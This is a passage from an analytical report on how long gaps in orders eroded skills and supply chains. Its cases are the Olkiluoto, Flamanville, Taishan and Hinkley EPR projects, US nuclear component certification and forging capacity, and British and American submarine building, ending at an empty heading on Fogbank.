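Finland's Olkiluoto 3 began regular production in April 2023, 13 years late. Its owner, TVO, had bought it at a fixed price, so most of the cost overrun fell on the builders, Areva and Siemens. TVO invested about €5.8 billion, according to NucNet's *Finland's Olkiluoto 3 begins commercial operation* (2023). France's Flamanville 3 connected to the grid in December 2024, 12 years late. The Cour des comptes puts its total, including interest and other costs, at €23.7 billion in 2023 prices. In Britain, EDF expects Hinkley's first reactor to start in 2030, five years late.

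### Newcomers at Olkiluoto

While crews were pouring the base slab of Olkiluoto 3 in 2005, someone changed the concrete mix to stop it from clogging the pumps. TVO and the Finnish nuclear regulator, STUK, learned of the change months later, when the test results for the finished concrete arrived (Routamo, 2023, *STUK's views on operating experiences from construction and commissioning phases of Olkiluoto*). STUK opened an investigation in 2006.

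Oedewald and Reiman took part in the Finnish inquiry and later interviewed people on the site. About 2,000 companies worked on the plant, and most of the subcontractors had no background in nuclear work. Most also thought the safety training was about avoiding accidents on the job. Some foremen could not explain what the part they were installing did for reactor safety, so they couldn't judge whether a change in method mattered. Managers had assumed welders and fitters only needed to follow instructions. In 2007, subcontractors who could not weld the containment's steel liner to the required quality made improper repairs.

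These firms lacked knowledge of nuclear rules and the reasons for them more than they lacked ordinary building skill. The long pause in reactor building helps explain why so many of them were new to nuclear work. STUK's director general, Laaksonen (2011), said in *Lessons for the next NPP projects, as learned from the Olkiluoto 3* that many makers of nuclear equipment had left the business, so Areva had to find new ones and teach them to work under nuclear rules. Without orders, reactor companies could not keep large design staffs, and many of the people who had designed the existing plants had retired.

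But Laaksonen also said that reactor vendors in the 1970s designed and made much of a plant themselves, whereas their successors rely on long chains of subcontractors. This change alone could have brought inexperienced firms to the site. Areva was also unused to STUK's practice of approving detailed designs before manufacturing could start, and it had begun construction with much of the design unfinished.

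Laaksonen said the turbine hall had been closer to "business as usual" than the rest of the project, and its builders could probably have finished near the original date. Turbine makers also supply other kinds of power stations, so they had stayed in practice. But the turbine hall is also subject to fewer nuclear safety rules, and it caused delays of its own from 2021.

In Areva's accounts, the estimated cost of purchased equipment rose to 2.3 times its original level between 2003 and 2023, while the estimates for engineering, civil works and construction each rose to between six and seven times theirs. Inexperienced people, an unfinished design or a bid that was far too low would each produce this pattern.

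### Flamanville's welds

Folz interviewed about 70 people and visited Flamanville and Taishan. He found a widespread loss of skills at EDF, at its suppliers and among inspectors. Specialists had retired and know-how had faded from disuse, even though EDF maintained the largest reactor fleet in Europe. Its engineers sometimes issued specifications that no one could meet, including one for the flatness of the base slab.

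Welding was the clearest case. In 2012, EDF found many defects in the welded brackets for the crane inside the reactor building, although the brackets had passed inspection. Another company had to make replacements with an easier design, which took more than a year. Areva found defects in 80 percent of the welds that attached fittings to the lid of the reactor vessel. Its repairs caused new defects, and the work continued until 2015.

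Welds made on the main steam pipes between 2013 and 2016 also fell short of the promised quality. Eight of them were hard to reach because they were where the pipes pass through the containment. EDF wanted to leave these eight as they were, or at least delay repairs until after startup, but the regulator refused in June 2019. Folz blamed a lack of competence at the companies involved and a shortage of qualified welders. The Sénat's *Les soudures de l'EPR de Flamanville*, from a parliamentary hearing that July, attributes the faults only in part to a loss of industrial skills.

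A Framatome component factory at Chalon-Saint-Marcel never closed, but Folz thought that a long period with too little work had badly eroded its know-how. The forgetting model predicts this kind of loss in a slowdown. Faults at the forge that supplied the vessel's lid added further delay.

Folz described nine groups of causes, and lost skills were only one of them. EDF had no full-time project director at Flamanville until 2015. When it began pouring concrete, it believed engineers had finished 40 percent of the design, or 2 million of an expected 5 million hours. By 2015 it expected the design work to take about 22 million hours, so the true share was closer to a tenth. Builders and designers eventually had to deal with about 4,500 modifications. New French rules on nuclear pressure equipment took years to settle, while factories were already making the parts.

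### What the inquiries could establish

Inquiries like these can document what went wrong and in what order, such as inspectors approving bad welds before anyone noticed the defects, and what welders, foremen and managers knew at the time. They cannot show how long Flamanville would have taken if EDF had started a reactor every few years since 1991, and Folz did not estimate how much the loss of skills cost.

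EDF broke down the overrun by cause, but had no category for lost skills. The value of its contracts had risen from €2.8 billion to about €8.35 billion by 2015. EDF attributed 35 percent of the increase to larger quantities and added work, 12 percent to regulation, 15 percent to delay, and 38 percent to mishaps and the cost of building the first of a series. Most damage from lost skills would fall under the last two categories, which total about €2.9 billion but also include much else, such as ordinary first-of-a-kind costs. Some of the extra quantities may also reflect lost skills, since an experienced design office might have estimated them better.

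Companies also have reasons to emphasize lost skills. This explanation lets them blame retirements and past governments rather than current managers, and it supports their requests for steady orders. Folz recommended a stable, long-term program of new reactors. When EDF declined to tell the Cour des comptes how profitable Flamanville 3 would be, it said the project's main aims had been to preserve the industry's skills and prepare for more EPRs.

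There are still good reasons to believe much of this testimony. Folz criticized EDF's management at length, although the company's chairman had commissioned him. STUK, which had no reactors to sell, reached similar conclusions about lost experience. The Cour des comptes also found a loss of quality culture, and in *La filière EPR* (2022) it faulted the project for overestimating the industry's ability to cope.

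Before anything went wrong, EDF was also already worried about losing skills. In the early 2000s it wanted to build a single demonstration reactor, partly to keep the industry competent, yet it planned to finish that reactor in little more than half the time its earlier ones had taken.

### The EPR and the Taishan comparison

The main rival explanation is that the EPR is hard to build. Its designers wanted to make a major accident ten times less likely than in the newest French and German plants. They gave it four independent safety systems instead of two, and two containment walls. The plant needs 400,000 tonnes of concrete, 1.8 times as much as EDF's previous model, and in places the reinforcing steel exceeds 500 kilograms per cubic meter of concrete. In the late 1990s, engineers shrank the buildings to save money, which left crews less room to install pipes and equipment.

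Folz nevertheless thought the EPR contained little new technology. The device that catches molten fuel after an accident was new, but most other features unfamiliar in France already worked in German reactors. But some problems clearly came from the design. During tests at Olkiluoto, engineers found strong vibration in a pipe connected to the reactor's cooling circuit, and Routamo reports that every EPR then needed a modification.

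The two EPRs at Taishan took more than twice as long to build as planned and went far over a budget that already allowed for a 20 percent overrun, even though China was building several other reactors at the time. As with China's first AP1000s, continuous practice was not enough to keep a new design on schedule.

It may have helped a good deal, though. Taishan's first unit took 110 months, about eight years less than either Olkiluoto 3 or Flamanville 3. Taishan's two reactors cost €12.35 billion at the October 2019 exchange rate, about what EDF then expected to spend on Flamanville 3 alone. Folz pointed to China's reserve of qualified welders, which had kept growing.

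He also listed advantages that had little to do with continuity. Taishan started four years after Olkiluoto and nearly two after Flamanville, so its builders could learn from both. They also had ample space, a project team that stayed on site throughout, and a second reactor from which to borrow parts. But the Chinese crews were working from a European design, so errors by out-of-practice European engineers could have slowed Taishan too, and the comparison would then understate the harm from the gap.

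Flamanville 3 can also be compared with earlier French reactors. It took 197 months from first concrete to fuel loading. Chooz B1, which began a new series in 1984 while France was still building steadily, took 142 months, though EDF was stretching out its schedules by then. Paluel 1, the first of an earlier series, had entered service after 100 months.

Judging by these plants, a well-practiced builder might have needed 100 to 142 months for a new French design. Against that more realistic schedule, Flamanville 3 was roughly five to nine years late, rather than the official 12. Lost experience probably accounts for a substantial part of that delay, given how many of the setbacks began with bad welds. The EPR's complexity, the unfinished design, the new rules and EDF's weak management also contributed, and nothing in the inquiries supports a precise estimate of how much was due to lost experience.

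### Hinkley Point C and its second unit

EDF began Hinkley Point C with experience from Flamanville and a minority stake in Taishan, but Britain's workforce and suppliers had to start almost from scratch. Lost skills feature less in the official explanations for the overrun than in the French ones. When EDF raised the cost estimate to between £25 billion and £26 billion in 2022, it said the pandemic had severely constrained people, resources and suppliers. The Cour des comptes adds that engineers had to adapt the EPR to British safety requirements and that the plant needed more material than planned, especially reinforcing steel.

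In 2024 EDF allowed more time for installing pipes, cables and equipment at Hinkley Point C, because this work had taken longer at other EPRs. Experience from those plants thus made the forecast more realistic but had not yet sped up the work. In February 2026 EDF announced another 12-month delay caused by the same stage of work, according to Construction Management's *Hinkley Point C hit by delay and cost hike*.

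Experience also passes poorly between companies. Flamanville gained little from Olkiluoto, even though it started two years later, partly because EDF and Areva were competing for export orders. The Cour des comptes reports that contracts and confidentiality rules still make it hard for EPR owners to share what they learn.

Hinkley's two reactors, like Vogtle's, should provide a better test of relearning. EDF's 2024 forecast assumes that Unit 2 will enter service 12 months after Unit 1, but no gain has been measured yet, and EDF's cost estimate combines the two units. Independently checked labor hours for the same task, such as fixing a ton of steel or pulling a kilometer of cable, would be more informative.

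A reactor can take longer to build than its predecessor even when builders have learned from the earlier project. Taishan's second unit took three months longer than the first overall, but it went from fuel loading to commercial operation in five months instead of eight. Folz explained that builders take parts from a second unit to keep work on the first moving, then catch up by applying what they learned from testing the first.

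The British government is counting on such lessons at Sizewell C, the next plant, whose design is 85 percent the same as Hinkley's. *Sizewell C* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, warns that no comparable plant anywhere has been finished on time and on budget. The committee also blames earlier governments' failure to deliver new nuclear plants for the poor terms Britain got from private investors, who can expect annual returns of more than 10 percent. Consumers may therefore still pay for the long gap in building through Sizewell's financing, even if its crews work faster than Hinkley's did.

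## Counts and surveys of nuclear component suppliers

Counts of certified companies indicate roughly how many suppliers left the nuclear industry during the long gap in US reactor orders, but they are less reliable for estimating how much the remaining companies can still make.

### What certification involves

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has certified makers of nuclear components since 1968. Its "N-type" certificates cover different kinds of work, such as making complete vessels and pumps, making piping and other parts, making supports, or installing components. According to ASME's *Nuclear Component Certification*, a company that holds a certificate has passed a survey of its quality-assurance program and may stamp its own products.

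Such a program consists largely of records. An inspector should be able to trace a valve body to the batch of steel it came from and see who welded it, what procedure they used, and what happened to any part that failed a test. Customers audit their suppliers, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects suppliers' programs, as the NRC's *The Vendor Times* (2025) describes.

Most of the cost of certification continues whether or not orders arrive. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Survival of the Nuclear Industry in the United States and Abroad* (1984), a study for Congress, put the certification fee at only $5,000 to $10,000 every three years. But a certified supplier also had to set aside part of its plant and at least one or two employees for the paperwork, which brought the total to between $25,000 and $150,000 a year. One supplier charged $300 for an ordinary valve and $4,000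 for the same valve with a stamp. Even if the whole markup went toward certification, the supplier would have to sell 7 to 41 stamped valves a year to cover that total.

### How far the count fell

At the end of 1982, about 400 companies in the United States and Canada held about 900 N-stamps. The number of American companies with stamps had fallen by 15 to 20 percent since 1979, which the Office of Technology Assessment thought was slow given that nobody was ordering reactors. Some companies kept their stamps because they impressed other customers, and some utilities gave certified companies non-nuclear work to help them survive. Reactor vendors expected two-thirds of their suppliers to leave within three to five years.

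*United States Nuclear Manufacturing Infrastructure Assessment* (Jessup and Kinsey, 2018), a study for the Department of Energy, cites an OECD report that the number of American certificate holders fell by more than 78 percent between the late 1980s and 2015. Jessup and Kinsey counted about 190 certificates held in the United States in 2018, 79 percent below the 1982 figure, though the earlier count includes Canada.

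Many companies hold several certificates, so the number of companies may have fallen by less. More than 70 companies held the certificate for parts and piping, the most common type. Between 70 and 190 companies were therefore certified in 2018, 52 to 83 percent fewer than the 400 in 1982.

The number of certificates fell from 900 to 190 over 36 years, an average of about 4 percent a year. At that rate, a five-year pause would remove about a fifth of them. Lockheed's factory lost experience far faster. But American suppliers could still sell spare parts to about 100 operating reactors, and an industry without such customers would probably lose its suppliers faster.

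These certificates belong to sites in the United States, but the owners may be foreign. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), an advocacy group, noted that many companies in the market are multinationals that often manufacture abroad.

Sandia National Laboratories gave a more positive account in *Global Trends of ASME "N-Stamp" Certifications for Nuclear Component Vendors*, which analyzed ASME's records from 1989 to 2020. American companies obtained more N-stamps than those of any other country throughout the period, with China second in recent years. Sandia concluded that American nuclear manufacturing was "alive and well", despite some consolidation. However, a country can lose most of its certificates and still have more than any other, so the ranking doesn't rule out a steep decline. The ranking also favors the United States, because the stamp is an American standard and suppliers of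 Soviet-type reactors use a Russian one.

### Certificates and skill

A company that gives up its certificate may still keep its skill. Some nuclear parts differ from ordinary ones only in their paperwork, so their makers stay in practice by serving other industries. After a merger, two workshops may keep operating under one certificate. Some designs also need fewer suppliers. The AP1000's supply chain had more than 600, while NuScale, which is developing a small reactor, expected to approve only 30 to 40 for safety-related parts.

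Jessup and Kinsey asked who could make NuScale's steam-generator tubes, which are about 90 feet long. Plymouth Tube could draw and straighten tubes of up to 130 feet, but it no longer had a nuclear quality program. Superior Tube had the program but could straighten tubes only up to 45 feet. Both would have needed to invest, though Plymouth was closer to having the manufacturing ability. A count of qualified suppliers would nevertheless include Superior and leave out Plymouth.

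Certified companies can also do poor work. Devanney, a critic of the certification system, points out in *The N-stamp* that Shaw, whose modules for Vogtle were late, held three N-type certificates. Devanney argues that buyers trusted the certificates instead of sending their own inspectors to the factory, as shipowners do. Some certificates are even weaker evidence of good work. In September 2025, ASME issued a three-year certificate to a Rhode Island company that had only "partially demonstrated" its quality program (ASME, 2025). The certificate does not let the company stamp parts, but a count of certificates could still include it.

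The French forge at Le Creusot stayed open and kept its nuclear customers, but its work was unreliable. Tests on the lid and bottom it made for Flamanville 3's reactor vessel found areas with too much carbon, which makes steel less tough. Areva, the forge's owner, then reviewed the forge's old records. In 2016 the French nuclear regulator announced that the files for about 400 parts made since 1965 contained irregularities, including altered or missing manufacturing data and test results.

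The falsified records are weak evidence that a shortage of orders causes decline, because they date back to before France's large building program and cover the years when the forge was busiest. They mainly show that false paperwork can hide bad work for decades. The carbon problem fits a loss of skill better, since the forge made the affected parts after orders had dried up, but the parts were for a new reactor design, which may also have contributed.

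### Very large forgings

A forge makes the biggest parts of a reactor vessel by squeezing a hot steel ingot into a ring or a dome. Forged steel is stronger than cast steel and has fewer flaws. Large modern reactors need "ultra-large" forgings, which Jessup and Kinsey define as those requiring a press of more than 10,000 tonnes and an ingot of more than 350 tonnes. The table converts their figures to metric tonnes.

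| Company | Country | Largest press (tonnes of force) | Largest ingot (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Steel Works | Japan | 14,000 | 650 |
| Doosan | South Korea | 13,000 | 540 |
| Lehigh Heavy Forge | United States | 9,100 | 272 |
| North American Forgemasters | United States | 9,200 | 168 |
| ATI | United States | 13,600 | 168 |
| Scot Forge | United States | 15,000 | 47 |

Two of the American companies have presses that are powerful enough, but none can handle a big enough ingot. Part of this gap exists because new reactors need larger parts than the old ones did, not because capacity was lost. American forges had also been growing, and in the few years before 2018 several invested more than $200 million of private money, including about $95 million for a press that North American Forgemasters opened in 2016. But few American factories outside the nuclear industry work with steel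 as thick as a reactor vessel's, and Jessup and Kinsey say the ability to do so has clearly diminished over 30 years.

A 2010 study for the Department of Energy estimated that an American ultra-large forge would cost more than $2 billion, about a third of it for equipment from foreign manufacturers. It advised against building one because foreign forges already had spare capacity. Shirvan expects the next pair of AP1000s to cost $8,300 per kilowatt. A $2 billion forge would add about $180 per kilowatt, or 2 percent, if its cost were spread over ten AP1000s, and 11 percent if it were spread over only two.

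Buying abroad avoids that expense. In 2005 Japan Steel Works was the only company making large nuclear-grade rings, which looked like a serious bottleneck. Doosan then expanded, and it made the vessels and steam generators for all four reactors at Vogtle and V.C. Summer. By 2018 Doosan could produce up to five sets of vessel forgings a year, and Japan Steel Works up to 12, if they made no other large components. American buyers had this option because other countries had kept ordering reactors, and a worldwide halt would have removed it.

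Clean Air Task Force's *Advanced nuclear energy supply chains* (2025) still described dependence on forges in Europe and Asia as unavoidable in the near term. Bain & Company's *A Clear Path for the New Nuclear Supply Chain*, which summarizes an April 2026 assessment that the consultancy supported, reports that current capacity for large reactor vessels can supply only zero to two American reactors a year. Lead times are so long that utilities need to order vessels well before their final decision to build.

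### Pumps and valves

Pump and valve makers fared better during the pause. Curtiss-Wright, an American company, made the main coolant pumps for the AP1000s at Vogtle and V.C. Summer and for the first four in China. Most valve makers for the American projects were also domestic, though some valves came from Switzerland and South Korea. In 2005 the engineering firm MPR had warned of possible shortages of control systems, piping, and castings for pumps and valves. Buyers encountered almost no shortages, partly because manufacturers had prepared for larger orders and partly because delays elsewhere in the projects gave them more time.

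But several suppliers had to build or expand factories to recover this capacity, and they struggled to relearn nuclear work. The most successful had stayed in practice by supplying the US Navy's reactors or nuclear projects abroad.

Supply could become tight again if many orders arrived together. A reactor plant has hundreds of nuclear valves of up to a dozen types, and a single company is unlikely to make every type. In 2018 only four American companies held the certificate for safety and relief valves. Dillon Allen, a consultant whose company studied the supply chain in 2026, says in Kaufman's *Next-gen nuclear has a chicken-and-egg problem* that shortages of smaller components would begin once the United States was building four to eight AP1000s and a handful of small reactors.

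### Replacing a missing supplier

Operating plants have long had to replace parts that nobody makes any more. *Supplying the Nuclear Industry*, from the Department of Energy's GAIN program, describes two ways for a company to supply safety-related parts. It can maintain its own nuclear quality program or use "commercial-grade dedication", in which tests and inspections show that an ordinary commercial part is good enough for a nuclear plant. Dedication can keep a product available after its maker drops its nuclear program, so a fall in the number of nuclear suppliers can overstate the loss of supply. Dedication can't make up for the loss of a forge that makes reactor vessels, because no ordinary commercial product resembles one.

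If no suitable part is available, engineers can sometimes copy the old one. A plant in Slovenia needed an impeller, the rotating part of a pump, for its fire-protection system, but the original manufacturer had gone out of business. Siemens measured the old part, built a digital model and 3D-printed a replacement, which the plant installed in 2017. The impeller was only 4.25 inches across, and printing is not yet practical for the largest components.

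Changing the plant to accept a different part costs more. A Westinghouse executive told Reuters Events that a design change typically costs $300,000 to $500,000 in engineering, licensing and drawings, before the cost of equipment (*Solving obsolescence a key part of the puzzle for nuclear life extensions*). The tests needed to prove that a new product is safe can also be slow. In the early 1980s, they took one to five years for some product lines.

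### Orders and new capacity

Building new reactors requires suppliers to expand, but most suppliers won't do so without orders. In a survey for GAIN's *Advanced Reactor Supply Chain Assessment*, individual companies said that expanding their own factories could cost $100 million to $1 billion. They said the main risk was that demand would never materialize. Buyers, meanwhile, hesitate to order until they know that suppliers are ready.

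One remedy is to order parts for many reactors at once. A study commissioned by the Nuclear Scaling Initiative, a campaign to build reactors in large numbers, proposes joint orders of 10 to 30 reactors (Nuclear News, *NSI report addresses supply chain bottlenecks*, 2026). The Vogtle and V.C. Summer projects ordered many of their components together, which cut the price of some key materials by as much as 25 to 30 percent.

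Some companies are entering the market before such orders arrive. Day & Zimmermann, an American contractor already certified for conventional boilers and pressure vessels, has added two nuclear certificates. Allen said his work on the study left him thinking the supply chain could expand more easily than he had expected.

The April 2026 assessment also concluded that factories in the United States and allied countries could probably support the 10 to 12 gigawatts of new reactors, or about ten AP1000s, that American utilities plan by 2040, provided the utilities ordered the largest components early enough. Other announced projects would add more than 30 gigawatts if all of them went ahead, and at two reactor vessels a year the combined program would take about two decades. The assessment forecast that workers would be harder to find than parts, with shortages of pipe welders, quality inspectors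 and experienced managers even for the smaller program.

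## Audits of submarine building after gaps in orders

Britain laid the keel of HMS Astute, the first of a new class of nuclear-powered attack submarines, in January 2001. The shipyard at Barrow, in northwest England, had not started a submarine for almost eight years. A government that wants its own nuclear submarines has few alternatives to reviving the industry that makes them, whereas a utility that finds reactors too expensive can build gas plants. Submarine programs therefore show how a gap in orders affects builders when the customer later returns with funding.

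### Lost skills at Barrow

RAND, an American research institute, studied Britain's Astute submarine program for the Ministry of Defence in *Learning from Experience* (2011). The Astute class was designed almost 20 years after the Vanguard class, which carries Britain's nuclear missiles. Employment at the shipyard fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Most of those who left were craftsmen, but many designers and engineers also retired or changed careers. The yard turned to building an oiler and amphibious ships, which are much simpler than submarines. This work kept some people employed but tied up designers the Astute project needed.

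Suppliers had left too. The ministry had expected to reuse many parts from older submarines, but most were no longer available, and finding new suppliers caused further delay.

Testing also suffered. Barrow had not tested and commissioned a nuclear submarine for about ten years, or the first submarine of a new class for almost 17 years. A few months after the Astute's launch in June 2007, an oil pump failed and two turbine generators ran metal on metal, damaging their bearings. RAND attributes the delays and mishaps of this period to lost knowledge and the lack of a structured test program.

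Barrow had also missed improvements that other yards made during the gap. Its workers still used pipes no longer than two meters, the longest that one person could carry into a hull, which required many extra welds. American yards had learned to fit out large sections before joining them. Simple models of forgetting leave out this kind of loss, in which a yard falls behind because others improve.

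In 2009 Britain's National Audit Office estimated that the contract for three boats would cost £1.35 billion, or 53 percent, more than its original price. The first boat was 57 months late.

The 20-year figure exaggerates how long the industry was idle. RAND's earlier study, *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007), dated Britain's design gap from the late 1980s to 1992, when early work on the Astute began. Detailed design did not start in earnest until 1997, and Barrow was still finishing the last Vanguard boat in 1999. Submarine work at the yard therefore declined over a long period but did not stop completely.

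### Causes other than the gap

The original price was too low. GEC Marconi, a defense company that had never designed a submarine, won the contract over VSEL, which had built most of Britain's nuclear fleet. VSEL's higher bid allowed for rising costs at suppliers that had been out of submarine work for years. GEC Marconi then cut its price further during negotiations, partly because both sides feared that a new government might cancel the program. It signed in March 1997 for £2.4 billion, less than the ministry had estimated. During the negotiations, the reserve for unexpected problems shrank from £451 million to £133 million, a reduction equal to about a quarter of the eventual overrun. A realistic price would have made the reported overrun smaller, but the submarines would have taken just as much work to build.

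The ministry had also given the contractor responsibilities it was not ready for. Hundreds of government engineers and designers had worked on the initial designs of earlier submarines, and about 50 officials had overseen construction of the Vanguard class at Barrow. For the Astute, the ministry gave GEC Marconi authority over the design and cut its own staff at the yard to four. It assumed that skilled officials would move to the private sector, but many had already retired or changed fields. The ministry did not understand how serious the problems were until 2002, when the program was more than three years late. The staff cuts came from a policy of shrinking government, which ministers might have pursued even if submarine orders had never slowed.

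New three-dimensional design software raised costs, although the ministry had expected it to save labor. The software needed extensive changes before it could handle a submarine, and few British designers knew how to use it.

As at Vogtle and Olkiluoto, crews started building before the design was finished. The contract tied payments to measures such as the length of pipe and cable installed, so the yard installed them early and had to rip some out later.

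RAND traces most of the program's lessons to the end of the Cold War and the decision to cut government spending, but its figures do not show how much each cause added to the overrun. The causes also made one another worse. A ministry with more experienced staff might have rejected the price, and a yard with more submarine designers might have mastered the software sooner. The Astute is good evidence that a gap can do serious damage, but the 53 percent overrun does not measure that damage.

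### Borrowing American designers

In 2003 the ministry sought help from Electric Boat, one of the two American yards that build nuclear submarines. About 100 of its designers and managers joined the project. Roughly a dozen worked at Barrow, and the rest sent drawings from the United States over a secure data link. The group set up the design software, which Electric Boat had learned to adapt for submarines, and helped produce a master schedule that tied design to construction. They also taught the yard's workers to stand hull sections on end while fitting them out. An Electric Boat employee eventually took charge of the whole project at Barrow.

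Britain had relied on American experience before, when it built its first nuclear submarine, HMS Dreadnought, with an American reactor plant. It could do so again because American yards had kept designing submarines. Electric Boat had finished most of the drawings for the Virginia class around 2002, which probably made it easier to spare people to help.

The borrowed methods did not always suit the British workforce. Barrow's craftsmen were used to sparse drawings and relied on years of practice to work out the building steps. The new drawings specified those steps in detail, which at first caused confusion and delay. The yard had to adapt the drawings to its workforce while workers learned to follow them.

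Design work began to progress after Electric Boat arrived, but the ministry also renegotiated the contract in 2003 and later raised its staff at the yard to more than 30. RAND credits the improvement to Electric Boat, the ministry's closer involvement and the contractor's growing expertise. Lessons from the Virginia class also saved several million dollars on each of the later boats.

### Keeping idle designers or rebuilding later

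American submarine orders also fell after the Cold War and stayed low through the 1990s. Designers still had work, because the Navy followed the Seawolf class with the Virginia class, whose first boat was delivered in 2004. But as the Virginia design work wound down, the Navy had no new nuclear submarine to design for the first time since it began building them. It asked RAND whether to keep paying designers through the gap or let them go and rebuild the workforce later.

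In its 2007 study, RAND assumed that design of the next missile submarine would start in 2014 and take 15 years and about 35 million hours, roughly as much as the Virginia class had needed. RAND modeled the workforce in three-month steps as people joined, quit, retired or lost their jobs. In the model, new hires were less productive and took up their colleagues' time, and there was a limit to how fast a yard could expand. If the workforce fell behind, the design finished late, and RAND added 1 percent to the design's cost for every 1 percent of delay.

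The cheapest choice was to keep about 800 designers and engineers if Electric Boat did the work, or about 1,050 if Newport News, the other yard, did it. The Navy would have needed only one of these groups, because the model gave the whole design to one yard. Both totals include people needed for other work during the gap, according to *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, a summary of the study (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007). At Electric Boat, that work always required at least about 400 people, so at most about half of the 800 would have lacked work at any time.

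The table gives the results in 2006 dollars.

| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest number of staff to keep | 800 | 1,050 |
| Delay if the yard lets staff go | About 3 years | About 7 years |
| Cost of keeping surplus staff until 2014 | $0.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Total cost if the yard keeps them | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Total cost if it lets them go and rebuilds | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
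| Total cost of a 20-year design started in 2009 | $2.9 billion | $2.9 billion |

Keeping people saves money because experienced designers train the recruits. A yard that starts with few experienced designers can't absorb many newcomers, and the shortage slows the project. At Electric Boat, the design would finish on time if the yard kept about 800 people, so keeping more would mostly add to the payroll. Letting people go would do more harm at Newport News because its work on a new aircraft carrier was due to end around 2015, which would leave it with fewer experienced designers when it had to rebuild its workforce.

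The savings depend on the assumed link between delay and cost, which RAND based on the Ohio, Seawolf, Virginia and Astute programs. Late designs did cost more, but changing requirements could cause both the delays and the higher costs, and keeping designers on the payroll would not prevent those changes. The model could also understate the savings because it leaves out the cost of redoing construction work when drawings arrive late, as happened on the Astute.

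Each extra year of waiting would cost about $100 million at Electric Boat and $150 million at Newport News. Even so, the case for keeping people at Electric Boat grew stronger when RAND moved the start from 2014 to 2018, because a yard that had let people go would have fewer mentors left by then. RAND did not model gaps lasting decades, but at $100 million a year, a thirty-year gap would cost Electric Boat about $3 billion, roughly as much as the new design.

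Designers can lose their skills even while they are employed. Both yards believed people who spent more than a year supporting existing submarines began to lose proficiency at new design. RAND suggested having them upgrade the Virginia class or design submarines that nobody would build. Germany funds a new submarine design every six years, and many are never built. But a team working on an early concept usually has only 25 to 50 people, so such projects could occupy only a small part of the workforce.

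RAND preferred starting the next design in 2009 and spreading the same work over 20 years instead of 15. The peak workforce would be about half as large, and designers would work on the new submarine during the gap. Compared with keeping surplus staff for a 15-year design, this would save 17 percent at Electric Boat and 22 percent at Newport News. The drawbacks were five more years of overhead, more time for the Navy to change its requirements and a greater risk that the technology would be out of date when the first boat went to sea. These savings depend on the longer project not creating extra work.

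### Why American output stayed low

In 2006 the Navy planned to order one attack submarine a year through 2011 and two a year after that. In June 2025 the yards were still building only about one Virginia-class attack submarine a year, half the Navy's goal, according to *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding* (Oakley 2026), testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office, the federal audit agency. The two boats the Navy accepted in 2025 were each more than three years late. The first Columbia-class boat, the Navy's new missile submarine, was at least 18 months behind its contract date. By then the Defense Department had invested more than $10 billion since fiscal 2018 to strengthen the submarine industry.

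The outlook for the Columbia has since improved. Gossrow (2026), in *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery*, reported in November that work rates had more than doubled. RAND's 2007 study assumed that the first of the new missile submarines would arrive in 2029, so the boat could miss its contract date and still arrive sooner than RAND assumed.

The experience shipyards lost in the 1990s is unlikely to explain their low output in 2025. If they lose 30 percent of their experience a year, ten years of steady building would close about 97 percent of the gap. If they lose it more slowly, the gap would have been smaller to begin with.

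A shortage of workers is a more likely cause. Oakley reports that the yards struggle to recruit, train and keep welders, pipefitters and machinists. New workers often leave for less physically demanding jobs that pay about the same. Older workers are retiring, and fewer young people are learning these trades.

Low hiring in the 1990s may be a delayed cause of this shortage. RAND found in 2007 that about half of the planning and production engineers at Newport News were over 50, as were most of the engineering support staff at Electric Boat. Someone who was 50 then would have been 68 in 2025. If a yard hires few people for a decade, the full effect may not appear until the previous generation retires, long after orders have recovered.

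In April 2025 the Navy changed a Virginia-class submarine contract to fund higher wages, and one builder soon found it easier to recruit and keep workers. But a yard that builds Coast Guard ships lost several workers in two weeks to a nearby shipyard that had raised its pay with Navy help. So higher wages can speed up submarine work partly by drawing skilled workers away from other shipbuilders.

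Suppliers are another constraint, because many of the outside firms that could build sections of a submarine are also short of workers and space. In 2007, RAND found most suppliers in reasonable health. Of 32 firms with significant submarine design work, only five thought they had no competitors, and about two-thirds expected to need a year or less to staff up for a new design. However, the survey could not include firms that had already closed, and it asked about design rather than the ability to make more parts. Its 32 replies also covered only a small part of the submarine program, which had more than 1,000 subcontractors at the time.

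The yards are also building two classes at once. The Navy wants one Columbia and two Virginia boats each year, and *Navy awards $76.6 billion for Virginia, Columbia-class submarines* (Ceder, 2026) reported a July order for five Columbia boats and nine Virginias. The Columbia is the Navy's top acquisition priority, so Virginia boats probably wait when workers or parts run short. Virginia production is slow partly because the yards have more work overall.

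Other Navy ships have had some of the same trouble. The latest version of the Navy's main destroyer was 22 to 58 months late in early 2026, and the 11 most recent lead ships had cost at least $8 billion more than planned. Oakley blames part of this record on the Navy's habit of starting construction before designs are complete, a habit that steadier submarine orders would not have changed.

### Budgeting for a gap

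In its 2011 study, RAND says that gaps in orders need not always be avoided, because keeping an industry busy also costs money, and the right choice depends on which course is cheaper. It did not conclude that Britain should have built submarines throughout the 1990s just to maintain skills at Barrow. The ministry's mistake was to set a price and schedule that made no allowance for rebuilding skills and suppliers. Complex projects normally hold 10 to 15 percent of their budget or more in reserve, but the Astute contract held about 5 percent.

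The United States still has no full estimate of what rebuilding its submarine industry will cost. In September 2026 Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, the Navy's "sub tsar", presented a plan to speed up construction of both submarine classes and meet delivery goals for 2031 and 2032 (Willett, 2026, *US Navy's 'Sub Tsar' Unveils Four-Pillar Plan to Accelerate Submarine Deliveries*). But Oakley found that neither of the two studies behind the Defense Department's recent funding requests compared alternatives or met any of the audit agency's other standards for economic analysis. Navy officials said they would need significantly more money than they had requested so far but could not say how much.

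## Attempts to recover lost weapons and space processes

Barrow could borrow designers from American yards, but when the only producer of something stops, nobody elsewhere is still doing the work. Engineers trying to make it again have to rely on records, surviving examples and any veterans they can find. Several American weapons and space programs have tried this after gaps of roughly 12 to 40 years. Their results give some idea of how much knowledge lasts without production, and therefore how much an industry might retain even after a long pause.

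### Fogbank

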